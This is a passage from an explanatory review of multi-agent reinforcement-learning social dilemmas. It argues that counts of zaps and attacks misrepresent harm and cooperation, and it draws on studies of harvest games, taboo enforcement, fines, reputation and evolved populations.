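Zap counts could easily miss this kind of loss. An agent guarding a single entrance may need only a few shots, especially if the others have learned to stay away. The apples those others lost would show up in the equality measure or in their individual scores, but the zap count and the peace metric would hardly change.

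A high group total can also obscure how the harvest is divided, even in games with other rules for the beam. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents to care about one another's results in a harvest game where the beam carries a large penalty. Agents that could observe the others' actual rewards produced the largest total harvest, but almost all of the extra harvest went to one of them.

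### How many taggers are best?

Perolat and colleagues also asked whether an agent does better with a tagging policy or a non-tagging one, and how this depends on the rest of the group. They used a Schelling diagram, whose horizontal axis shows how many of the other players have chosen one of two options. One curve shows what a player earns by choosing that option too, a second shows what it earns by choosing the alternative, and a third shows the group's average.

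After 3,000 episodes of training, the tagging curve was above the non-tagging curve at every point. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it gave a player a higher reward whatever the others did. So the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, was for everyone to tag.

The group average, however, was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers in a group of twelve. If everyone follows their own interest, there is too much tagging. But the best group still contains some taggers, so labelling tagging as defection and not tagging as cooperation would misdescribe this game.

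In the diagram for 500 episodes, each additional player who switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the returns of everyone else, taggers and non-taggers alike. By 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, another switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. A plausible reason is that a tagger gains from a rival that cannot shoot back, while a non-tagger faces one more agent that is free to harvest and loses a tagger that had been limiting the number of harvesters.

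According to the appendix, the two groups in the diagram differed in whether they could tag. The diagram doesn't show how often the agents with the beam fired it, or whether the group would have done better still if all twelve had kept the beam and used it less.

### How later studies read the result

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) attributes the recovery in the 2017 study to exclusion, with no voluntary restraint. That fits the results reported by Perolat and colleagues, whose orchard survived because some agents were always in time-out.

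Wu then tested whether reputation could protect the apples instead. Each of ten agents rated the players it could see. Eating one of the last two apples in view lowered a player's rating, and sparing one raised it. An agent that saw no apples lowered its rating of every player nearby. Firing at a player with a good reputation also lowered the shooter's rating, but firing at one with a bad reputation did not. Each agent's reputation counted towards its own reward.

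Without reputation, the average agent's return peaked near 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50, while sustainability dropped from roughly 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery over 10,000 episodes, although the earlier group had begun to improve after about 1,500. With reputation, returns rose above 110, and the groups were more sustainable and more peaceful.

So a larger harvest does not require more tagging. But the comparison does not show that selfish agents will find the peaceful solution by themselves, because Wu's reward directly favoured it. Reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1 and depended partly on not firing at players in good standing, was added to the reward at every step. Over 1,000 steps it could add up to 1,000 points, compared with about 110 from apples.

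Wu also measured "punishment accuracy", the share of tags that hit players with a negative reputation. It was highest when all agents shared their opinions with the whole group. Those groups collected the most apples, but they were less equal than the groups without reputation and slightly less peaceful than the other groups with reputation. Wu suggests that a player with a negative reputation may have been tagged repeatedly, with little chance to restore it. A zap count alone would not show this change in who was hit.

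The recovery also seems to depend on how the agents learn. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the original course of events with deep Q-networks, in a single run. When they switched to PPO, which learns only from recent play, agents rewarded for apples alone stripped the orchard and never recovered. Caftory and colleagues suspect that once every agent is greedy, recent play contains too few examples of better behavior. Deep Q-networks also store older experience, but Wu's agents used them too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

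Caftory and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict which of two episodes would score higher on a chosen group measure, and used its predictions as the agents' reward. When they chose efficiency and peace together, peace was higher than when they chose efficiency alone, and efficiency was no lower. As in Wu's experiment, the designers had built peace into the reward.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), selfish agents again depleted the apples earlier and earlier as they got better at collecting them. Some agents then learned to imitate how sustainably the others behaved. This gave the others a reason to be less selfish, and harvests and sustainability recovered.

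Tagging can also almost disappear while the apples last. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents for shared objectives, most of which gave extra weight to players who were doing badly. Under most of the learning methods, the total number of zaps fell towards zero, and apples remained at the end of the 500-step episodes. In that version a zap only moves its target to a random starting place, so firing more could not have reduced the number of harvesters for long. The apples must have lasted mainly because the agents limited how much they ate.

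### Counting apples instead of zaps

That harvest game comes from *SocialJax*, a set of fast test environments that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built for studying social dilemmas. They score cooperation in it by the number of apples remaining on the map, because agents must leave enough apples for the supply to renew itself and the agents' returns alone do not fully describe their behaviour.

This measure detects the damage that Perolat and colleagues saw in their second phase. Agents trained with PPO for their own rewards left an average of 0.91 apples on the open map, while those trained for a common reward left 23.68. Their returns were 67 and 420, respectively.

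Guo, Shi and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams, but chose their cooperators and defectors by the reward the agents had trained on, not by their tagging. On the open map, a single defector was enough to cause severe losses for everyone else, typically by eating the last apple in a patch. When the apples were in two separate rooms, comparable damage took more than one defector, because a lone defector that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

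In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that language-model teams, too, all eventually exhausted the apples, and that one cooperative agent in a mixed group could not prevent it. Even the strongest model, which reasoned about the dilemma in its notes, still depleted the shared supply or was exploited.

Counting the remaining apples has its own weakness, as Guo, Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because the count is also high when agents pick nothing. Their most altruistic agents, which were rewarded for others' gains, left 37.67 apples on the open map, more than the agents trained for a common reward. But their return was only about 255, compared with 420 for the common-reward agents, because they sometimes avoided picking apples so that others could have them.

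## Games in which the beam punishes, gives or starts an exchange

In the commons game, tagging helped the group only as a by-product of competition for apples. In other games, the designers give the beam a specific purpose, such as punishing players who break a rule, giving something away or starting a trade. A log that records only zaps would look much the same in all of these games.

### The berry game

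*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents learn to enforce and follow rules. Eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, share a board for 1,000 steps and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth four points. The agents don't compete for berries because they grow back quickly, so no agent gains by getting a rival out of the way, which was the motive for firing in Gathering.

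Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, every further berry it eats is worth one point instead of four. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn by trial and error which berry caused the drop.

The experimenters could make a colour taboo. An agent that eats a taboo berry changes colour in the view of the other agents, although it can't see the mark itself. The mark changes what a landed zap is worth:

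| | Shooter | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit on a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hit on an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The shooter loses 20 points for every hit, but if the target is marked, the shooter also collects the 35 points that the target loses. The hit then removes the mark. A miss takes time but loses the shooter no points.

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second made only the poisonous berry taboo, and the third made both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry taboo. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

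A punishment takes 35 points from the target. A poisoned agent loses three points on each later berry, so after twelve berries it has lost 36. An agent that learns from one punishment to leave pink berries alone therefore loses fewer points in the long run than it would have lost to poison.

### How punishment rose and fell

Köster and colleagues counted punishing hits on marked and unmarked agents separately over the course of training.

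The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked players. They learned this fastest where nothing was taboo, because no zap could earn a reward there. In the populations with taboos, hits on marked agents then rose sharply as the agents got better at spotting, chasing and hitting rule-breakers. Once punishment became reliable, the agents ate fewer taboo berries, and the number of punishments fell.

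A low count of punishments in this game can mean either that the agents are bad at punishing, as they are early in training, or that few offenders are left, as is the case later. The time that agents spend marked is also ambiguous, since it falls both when agents obey the rule and when others punish them promptly. The number of taboo berries eaten distinguishes these cases because it counts violations directly, and it fell along with the punishments.

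Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. After early training, they collectively earned less than the populations with taboos, even though punishing reduced those populations' earnings.

The harmless taboo led to more punishment early in training, as one would expect with twice as many forbidden berries on the board. Oddly, populations with this extra taboo then learned to avoid poison faster and more thoroughly, and ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total than populations with only one kind to avoid. They also earned more for part of the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the difference in earnings was statistically significant in three of them, or in two after correcting for ten comparisons.

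Their explanation is that chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offender has eaten, so a second taboo gives the agents more practice. Better enforcement then makes the important rule easier to learn.

Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was strong (−0.79) across the 15 populations with one taboo, but weaker (−0.39) with two taboos, where it could easily have arisen by chance. Such correlations are also hard to interpret because the agents all react to one another.

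Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by putting copies of them in an empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to zap a marked player and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The best evidence that the extra taboo made the difference still comes from the experiment itself, because the researchers decided which populations got it.

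*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier preprint by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), tracks mistaken punishments in each population. With one taboo, some populations that had learned to punish accurately later relapsed into zapping unmarked players, but no population with two taboos did. In a plot of total zaps, such a relapse could look like renewed enforcement of the rule.

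### Why a raw count misleads here

After the random firing of early training, the populations without rules look the most peaceful by a count of landed zaps, but they kept poisoning themselves and earned the least. The populations with two taboos would look the most aggressive while they were learning to enforce the rules, shortly before they overtook the others.

The total number of zaps doesn't show whom the agents target. For example, two hypothetical groups could each land 40 zaps in an episode, one mostly on marked agents and the other on almost anyone.

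| | Accurate group | Indiscriminate group |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on marked agents | 38 | 5 |
| Hits on unmarked agents | 2 | 35 |
| Points lost by targets | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Net result for shooters | +530 | −625 |
| Net result for the group | −870 | −2,025 |

Targets lose as many points in a group that enforces a rule as in one that fires at random. Each landed zap takes exactly 35 points from its target, whatever the state of the board, so landed zaps measure direct harm better here than in Gathering. But the count doesn't separate the two groups, although the group that fires at random loses more than twice as many points in total.

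The accurate shooters zap to earn points, as agents did in Gathering, and each receives 15 points for hitting a marked player. "Enforcement" therefore describes what the zaps do for the group, not why the agents fire them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rule and a large reward for enforcing it, and so did not show that punishment would arise without them.

### Fines in Harvest and Cleanup

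In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a beam that fines the player it hits, with no reward for hitting anyone. They also penalized some of the agents for differences between their own rewards and other players'.

When a fine hits, the target loses 50 points and the shooter loses one. Neither player loses points on a miss. An apple is worth one point, so a hit takes away the value of 50 apples, but the target stays in play and can keep picking apples.

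Five agents played each of two games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest has the same kind of regrowth rule as the commons game. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent would do best to stay among the apples while others clean.

To confirm that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues made some agents cooperate in Harvest by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-ride by removing their ability to clean. These definitions of cooperating and free-riding did not involve firing the beam, unlike the 2017 definition for Gathering.

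The agents learned from a subjective reward based on an economic model of inequity aversion, or dislike of unequal outcomes:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is what agent i has just earned and N is the number of players. Each e is a running total of a player's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Without this total, players would seem unequal at almost every step, because two players rarely pick an apple at the same moment. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind others, which Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy, and β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they call guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

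With five players and α = 5, an envious agent loses 1.25 points per step for every point by which another player is ahead. It loses one point when it fires, but the shot eliminates the other player's lead. The agent can therefore learn to fine other players without taking the state of the orchard into account.

In Harvest, one envious agent among five could keep the harvest sustainable by fining the players who took too many apples. When the researchers delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with the overpicking, effective policing did not develop.

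Envy had no such benefit in Cleanup, where the beam and its penalties were the same but players had to do extra work rather than hold back. Penalizing players for standing among the apples may discourage them from standing there, but it does little to make cleaning attractive. Guilt worked better, and in groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste.

The fines were also wasteful. Each landed fine destroys 51 points, so the group loses points overall unless the fine saves at least 51 apples. Even after the fines, groups with envious agents earned much more in Harvest than groups of ordinary learning agents. But Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" because fines used up so much of the harvest. A count of apples alone would leave out the points lost to fines.

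An envious agent imposes these fines because it treats another player's lead as a loss to itself, much as the hostile policy in the experiment by Morri and colleagues treated a partner's gains. It has the same reason to fine a player who stripped a patch as one who happened to find a full one. Overpickers may still receive most of the fines, because they are the ones who pull ahead and because picking less is one way to avoid a fine. Someone who read the log as evidence of a competitive disposition would be right about the agent but could be wrong about how its shots affected the group.

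### Just and unjust punishment

Agents may punish cooperators as well as defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, counted the two separately, calling punishment of defectors just and punishment of cooperators unjust. In their game, five agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and may then punish one another. The game has no grid or beam, so agents don't have to aim and every attempt to punish succeeds.

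In direct punishment, the two players in a round judge each other, while in third-party punishment, agents who took no part in the round judge them. In both kinds, the punisher loses ten points and the target loses three, but the punisher gets some points back if the target had defected.

Whether the agents learned to punish depended on the size of this refund. With a refund of seven points, a justified punishment left the punisher with a net loss of three points. The agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation did not take hold. With a refund of twelve points, the punisher had a net gain of two points, and cooperation spread under every arrangement.

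At first, populations that used only direct punishment punished the most and directed the smallest share of their punishments at defectors, so the agents had little reason to cooperate. After about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, the agents began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350, and by about episode 475 these populations punished less than any others.

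Third-party punishers chose their targets better from early on, and their populations reached a higher level of cooperation, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. With the larger refund, an unjust punishment reduces the two agents' combined reward by 13 points, while a just one reduces it by one, so even a few mistakes can noticeably lower the total reward. Populations with direct punishment cooperated slightly less but ended with a higher total reward. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, partly because they had twice as many chances to punish the wrong agent.

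The number of punishments is therefore a poor measure of how well a population is doing, and the level of cooperation isn't enough to judge this either. Dasgupta and Musolesi had to measure the total reward to find out which arrangement left the agents best off.

The share of just punishments also has a weakness, because it depends on how many defectors there are. Suppose the agents punish 80 per cent of defectors and 5 per cent of cooperators. If half of all players defect, about 94 per cent of punishments are just. If only one player in twenty defects, the share falls to about 46 per cent, although the agents punish each group at the same rate as before. In the populations with third-party punishment, the just share fell as cooperation rose. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents saw too few defectors to learn to target them accurately. That is plausible, but some of the fall could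 be due to this arithmetic.

Agents decide for themselves whether to punish in both of these studies and in the berry game, but not in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022). Its agents choose roles, and the model applies sanctions automatically from a table, shared by the whole group, that sets how much each role rewards or punishes every other. A search procedure alters the table at random and keeps the changes that raise the group's average payoff, after allowing for the number of rules. An agent in this model issues many punishments because the table assigns many to its role, so the count does not measure the agent's inclination to harm anyone.

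### Beams that give or trade

*Melting Pot 2.0* is a particularly good place to see how much the rules matter, because it contains more than 50 games built with the same tools. In several of them, one player aims a beam at another with very different results:

| Game in *Melting Pot 2.0* | What the beam does | Effect on the player it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Removes a player for a while | Loses time in which it could have picked apples |
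| Territory | Removes a player after two hits | Loses its chance to hold and claim resources |
| The "in the Matrix" games | Starts an exchange scored by a payoff table | Gains or loses, depending on what both players carry |
| Gift Refinements | Hands over a token | Gains |

In the "in the Matrix" games, players walk around collecting items that stand for strategies, such as cooperating and defecting. When one player's beam hits another, the game rewards both players based on what the two are carrying. A player carrying three cooperation items and one defection item counts as cooperating three-quarters of the time.

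Suppose such a player fires at one that carries only cooperation items, with the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier: 3 points for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. The shooter earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 points, and the player it hits earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25. Without the shot, neither would have earned anything from the other.

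The shooter took slight advantage of its partner, which would have earned 3 points from a full cooperator. But the selfishness came from the items the shooter had collected beforehand. A player could thoroughly exploit others while rarely firing, or fire at everyone it meets and still be generous.

In Gift Refinements, landing many beams is a sign of generosity, or at least of trust, because the giver parts with something and depends on others to give in return. Counting these beams as aggression would rank the players roughly backwards.

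For games this varied, scores are a more useful common measure than actions. *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests that researchers who add newly trained agents to a group of existing bots can check whether the bots' average score drops, and whether any loss falls on a few of them. The bots' scores would reveal damage done by overpicking as well as by zapping. Adding up everyone's score would not work for every game, since the total is always zero in the purely competitive ones.

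### Is punishment aggression?

One could argue that the old label, aggression, was right. A punished agent loses 35 points in the berry game and 50 in Harvest. By the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, this loss harms the agent, whatever it did before. Psychologists also count instrumental aggression as aggression, so a shot can be aggressive even if it serves a good purpose.

This is largely correct for a single shot, and the table for the berry game supports it, since targets lose the same amount whether or not the shots are accurate. But groups with more punishment don't necessarily contain more harm overall, because a count of zaps leaves out the harm done by the poison and by stripping an orchard. Punishment belongs in a total meant to measure how much damage players do to each other with the beam, but that total can be misleading about which group's members are worse off.

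The harmless taboo makes it hard to excuse all rule enforcement. An agent punished for eating the taboo berry has harmed neither itself nor others, yet it loses the same 35 points. The group benefits later, because it gets better at enforcing the rule that matters. Whether this benefit justifies the penalty is a moral question that zap counts cannot settle.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, point out that human norms can do harm by entrenching inefficient economic systems or discriminating unfairly. Their agents learn to predict which behaviour the group would punish, and have a built-in incentive to punish accordingly. This amplifies patterns that arise by chance early in training. In two dilemmas the agents learned helpful norms and earned more, but the mechanism would support a bad norm in much the same way.

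*Why Was I Sanctioned?*, a short paper by Lloyd and Lewis in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), cites studies showing that many sanctions come from error, delayed reactions or blind revenge, and that some are retaliation against an earlier punishment. Lloyd and Lewis conclude that an agent shouldn't assume it has broken a rule merely because somebody has punished it. Likewise, a researcher who sees a punishment in a log shouldn't assume that the punished agent broke a rule.

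### What a log needs to contain

Vinitsky and colleagues provide most of what is needed to tell these cases apart. They define a sanctioning opportunity as a moment when one agent could punish another, which in their games means that the target is within range of the beam. For each opportunity they record four things:

(i, j, c, z)

Agent i could fire, and agent j is the possible target. The context c is what i had observed up to that point, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if it didn't. In the paper's games, agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, so i's current view is enough context. The current view would not be enough in the commons game, because an agent that has just stripped a patch looks like any other.

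Recording the zeros may seem excessive, but without them there is no way to tell a selective shooter from an indiscriminate one that happens to live among offenders. In an invented example, two agents each land 50 zaps:

| | Selective agent | Indiscriminate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to zap an offender | 50 | 800 |
| Offenders zapped | 40 | 40 |
| Chances to zap a non-offender | 1,000 | 200 |
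| Non-offenders zapped | 10 | 10 |
| Rate against offenders | 80% | 5% |
| Rate against non-offenders | 1% | 5% |

The agents zap the same number of times, and 80 per cent of each agent's zaps are correct. One of them is responding to what its targets have done, but this is visible only in the opportunities each agent had to zap.

Vinitsky and colleagues call every such zap a "disapproval event", and every opportunity that passes without one an "approval event". These names suit a model in which everyone knows that the beam expresses disapproval, but calling every zap disapproval is otherwise as much of an assumption as calling every zap aggression. In Gathering, for example, an attempt to monopolise the apples would count as disapproval, and an agent that was busy eating would count as approving of its neighbour.

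Their comparison with car horns shows why counts are hard to interpret. Drivers honk to rebuke each other but also to warn of danger, and a driver who hears a warning may still feel rebuked. A bystander can usually guess the meaning from what happened just before, but a record of honks per hour would help little.

The log should also include the payoff rule: what a hit does to each agent's score or playing time, and whether that changes with the target's behaviour. In the berry game, a shooter loses 20 points for hitting an unmarked agent but gains 15 for hitting a marked one. An observer who doesn't know this could easily misread why marked agents are shot at so often. In Gift Refinements, an observer who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the player hit by the beam has lost anything.

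Some cases are ambiguous even with a complete log. Köster and colleagues could count a hit on a marked agent as correct punishment only because the game marked offenders. Their count includes any shot that was meant for someone else and hit a marked agent by chance. Harvest does not mark offenders, so the researcher has to decide how few apples must be left in a patch before taking one is an offence, and the number of "just" fines will depend on that choice.

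## Attempts and hits: Clean Up agents and evolved populations

Few researchers keep a log as full as the one Vinitsky and colleagues describe, but two recent studies at least count hits separately from attempts, one in a small two-player game and the other in simulated worlds with tens of thousands of agents. In both studies, the groups being compared differ much more in how often an agent attacks than in how many hits or kills it makes.

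### The two-player river game

Morri and colleagues counted zaps in CleanUp-Lite. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, designed this game as a cut-down version of Cleanup. The board is four squares wide and five squares high, with an orchard in the left column and a river in the right. A player earns one point for each apple and nothing for cleaning, which it does by walking onto a dirty square. New dirt appears in the river on 35 per cent of steps, and the chance of a new apple at each step depends on the number of dirty squares, P:

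chance of a new apple = 1 − min(1, P/3)

With three or more dirty squares, no apples grow. The game starts with exactly three, so somebody has to clean before anyone can eat.

A zap in this game has no direction. If the other player is within two squares, the zap has a 90 per cent chance of freezing that player for five steps. A frozen player can't pick apples or clean, and zapping it again has no effect. Neither player gains or loses points from the zap itself.

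Every landed zap therefore takes exactly five steps from its target, unless the episode ends first. As with a time-out in the orchard games, the harm depends on what the target would have done in that time, but here the shooter can also lose if the target was the only one cleaning. Five steps without cleaning add 1.75 dirty squares on average, which cuts the chance of a new apple from 100 per cent to a little over 40 per cent if the river started clean.

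### Three pairings

The cooperative agent chooses actions by adding a weighted estimate of its partner's expected reward to its own. Morri and colleagues first trained it with a copy of itself, then paired it with an agent that used PPO to maximize only its own reward. In the third pairing, the PPO agent faced the switching agent, which has a cooperative policy and a hostile one.

The switching agent compares each of its partner's actions with the behavior expected of a cooperative partner and keeps a running total of the shortfall. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its hostile policy for a set number of steps, then resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation.

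The table shows zap counts over all of training, averaged over five runs, with the reported spreads. The hit rates are calculated from these averages.

| Pairing | Attempted zaps | Landed zaps | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 ± 1,700 | 3,300 ± 600 | 30% |
| Cooperative agent with PPO | 31,000 ± 18,000 | 6,000 ± 5,000 | 19% |
| Switching agent with PPO | 60,000 ± 29,000 | 12,000 ± 5,000 | 20% |

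If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference in attempts between the first and last rows is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the switching agent zapped PPO more than the cooperative agent did is weaker, with differences of about two standard errors for both attempts and hits. The rise in hits from the first row to the second could easily be due to chance.

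Morri and colleagues describe the switching agent as substantially more aggressive and conclude that zapping became a prominent part of its hostile policy. But the cooperative agent, which has no hostile policy, also made nearly three times as many zap attempts with PPO as with a copy of itself, so its count seems to depend on its partner as well as its own aims. Morri and colleagues suggest that agents trained by different methods may interact more adversarially.

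The table counts zaps by the paper's own agents but not by PPO, so we cannot tell whether the cooperative agent was responding to attacks. If the first row combines the zaps of both copies, each copy made only about 5,500 attempts, and the contrast with the other rows is even greater.

As in Gathering, some zaps were probably random, because the training method rewards a degree of randomness and the totals include early training.

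### What a low hit rate means

A low hit rate suggests bad aim in a game with a directional beam, but agents in CleanUp-Lite don't aim their zaps. A miss there means that the target was too far away or already frozen, or that the zap failed by chance, which has a 10 per cent probability.

If Morri and colleagues kept the original 90 per cent chance of success, a player that zapped only when its rival was in range and not frozen would have a hit rate of 90 per cent. The observed rates would then mean that the agents wasted about two-thirds of their attempts in self-play and nearly four-fifths against PPO. The orchard and river are three columns apart, so an agent picking apples cannot hit one that is cleaning.

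Firing at random would have achieved at least as high a hit rate. Two players on random squares are within two squares of each other 44 per cent of the time if a diagonal step counts as two squares, or 67 per cent if it counts as one. After allowing for the 10 per cent of zaps that fail and for zaps at a frozen rival, a player that chooses among its six actions at random should hit with roughly 30 to 40 per cent of its attempts.

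A competent agent can also have a low hit rate. Suppose an agent stays beside its rival and zaps at every step. It needs 1.1 attempts on average to land a zap, and then makes five more that do nothing because the rival is frozen. Its hit rate is only 16 per cent, but its rival spends 82 per cent of the game unable to move. The switching agent's 20 per cent could therefore come from firing carelessly at a distant partner or from firing constantly at a frozen one.

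The landed zaps are easier to interpret. The switching agent's 12,000 hits froze its partner for about 60,000 steps, compared with 16,500 steps for the 3,300 hits in self-play.

### Scores in the river game

The players' combined score, which Morri and colleagues call social welfare, was higher in both mixed pairings than when two PPO agents played together. They measured it over the last ten episodes of training:

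| Pairing | Combined score | Apples picked by PPO | Dirt cleaned by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PPO | 14 ± 5 | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 |
| Cooperative agent with PPO | 18 ± 5 | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 |
| Switching agent with PPO | 16 ± 2 | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 |

On average, the PPO agent picked twice as many apples with the switching agent as with another PPO agent, even though the switching agent froze it thousands of times during training. This doesn't establish that the zaps taught it to cooperate, because the baseline is two PPO agents in the score table but two cooperative agents in the zap table. There is no zap count for two PPO agents, which may have zapped each other even more.

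Both measures are available for the two mixed pairings. The switching agent landed twice as many zaps as the cooperative agent, its partner cleaned more, and the combined score was slightly lower. The spreads overlap, so this is weak evidence that the extra zaps did damage. A version of the switching agent that could not zap would be a better comparison.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same switching method had raised the combined score with PPO from 2 to 5.99, out of a possible 6. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less in CleanUp-Lite because the main difficulty is coordinating the work. A player that freezes its partner also loses any cleaning the partner would have done.

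Meulemans and colleagues found that less zapping went with higher scores in this game. They trained "learning-aware" agents to take into account that their partners were still learning, and so to influence what the partners learned. Ordinary learners zapped less when paired with these agents than with agents trained by other methods, and both sides earned more. Two learning-aware agents playing together zapped even less.

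The ordinary learners also ended up doing more of the cleaning than their learning-aware partners, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as exploitation. Zap counts alone would not have shown this, because the exploited players were zapping less. They still earned more overall than they did with the other agents.

### Zaps between agents with a shared goal

Agents may keep zapping even when none of them gains from another's loss. The agents in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, which share one objective, also played the full-size Clean Up. Their total zaps fell during training but settled at 50 to 100 per 500-step episode. They also made about 200 cleaning actions, or two to four for every zap.

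The study doesn't report how many zaps hit, so the remaining zaps could be misses, leftover randomness or actions that served some purpose. A zap in these games only moves its target to a random spot, and a target moved from the river to the orchard might even benefit. Calling these 50 to 100 zaps aggression would require at least some evidence that they hit and that the targets were worse off for being moved.

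In the harvesting game, zaps fell towards zero under most methods, but not under HAPPO or a version of it with a mild preference for fairness. Plain HAPPO and HATRPO both aim to increase the group's total reward, but they limit the size of each learning step differently. Agents trained with HATRPO almost stopped zapping, while those trained with HAPPO did not. A difference in zap counts can therefore come from the training method even when the agents' goals are identical.

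SocialJax measures cooperation in Clean Up by the number of river squares cleaned, which is much closer to what matters in the game than a zap count. Guo, Shi and colleagues found that agents trained for their own reward cleaned about 9 squares and earned almost nothing, while agents trained for a common reward cleaned about 110 and earned 970. The measure is still imperfect, because agents that exchanged part of their rewards cleaned about 107 squares but earned up to 1,780.

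### Evolved agents that kill

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, by Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), describes agents with no reward function. Each agent inherits a small neural network from a single parent, with random changes, and does not learn during its life. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce. Behaviour that helps them do so becomes more common over generations.

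An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three block of squares directly in front of the attacker. The victims' resources drop where the victims stood. The attacker can then eat these resources, so a kill provides food, unlike a tag in Gathering.

Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see a seven-by-seven patch around them with blind agents, which could sense only their own state, the resources on their own square and their compass direction. They ran each type four times in worlds of several sizes. The results from the largest world, 1,024 squares on a side, show how misleading a count of attacks can be. The first two rows of the table and the population figures come from the study, and the other figures are calculated from them.

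| Largest world | Sighted agents | Blind agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps on which an agent attacks | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Kills per agent per 1,000 steps | 11 | 16 |
| Average population | 63,000 | 23,000 |
| Attacks per step, whole population | 950 | 1,480 |
| Kills per step, whole population | 690 | 350 |

Blind agents attacked more than four times as often as sighted agents but killed only about 1.4 times as often. Multiplying each attack rate by the kills per attack gives 0.015 × 0.73 = 0.011 kills per agent per step for sighted agents and 0.065 × 0.24 = 0.016 for blind agents. Every victim belongs to the same population as its killer, so these figures are also an agent's risk of dying in an attack at each step, about one in 90 for sighted agents and one in 65 for blind agents.

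For the whole population, the order reverses: the sighted agents killed about twice as many in total as the blind agents, because there were nearly three times as many sighted agents. The blind agents still made about one and a half times as many attacks. The number of attacks therefore doesn't measure either the total deaths in a population or the danger to an individual, which is better measured by kills per agent.

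### Averages and an extinction

These calculations multiply the average attack rate by the average kills per attack, which can give the wrong kill rate if the two vary together. In the 256-by-256 world, for example, one blind population attacked on 0.5 per cent of steps and made 1.07 kills per attack, while another attacked on 3.3 per cent of steps and made 0.45. Multiplying the averages for all four runs suggests that blind agents killed about 1.4 times as often as sighted ones, but multiplying within each run and then averaging gives a ratio of 1.1.

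The next table uses the second method. It leaves out one blind run in the smallest world, for reasons explained below.

| Squares per side | Attack rate, sighted | Attack rate, blind | Blind-to-sighted ratio, attacks | Blind-to-sighted ratio, kills per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 6.5% | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 512 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 256 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

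The excluded population died out before the end of the run, and its last few agents pushed the average attack rate up to 56 per cent. Including this run raises the blind agents' average in the smallest world from 1.1 to 14.8 per cent, so they appear to attack 13 times as often as the sighted agents. In the other three runs, blind and sighted agents attacked at nearly the same rate.

Averaging within each run could still hide changes over time, particularly among the blind agents, whose behaviour was much less stable. Counting kills at each step would avoid this problem.

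### Aim or crowding

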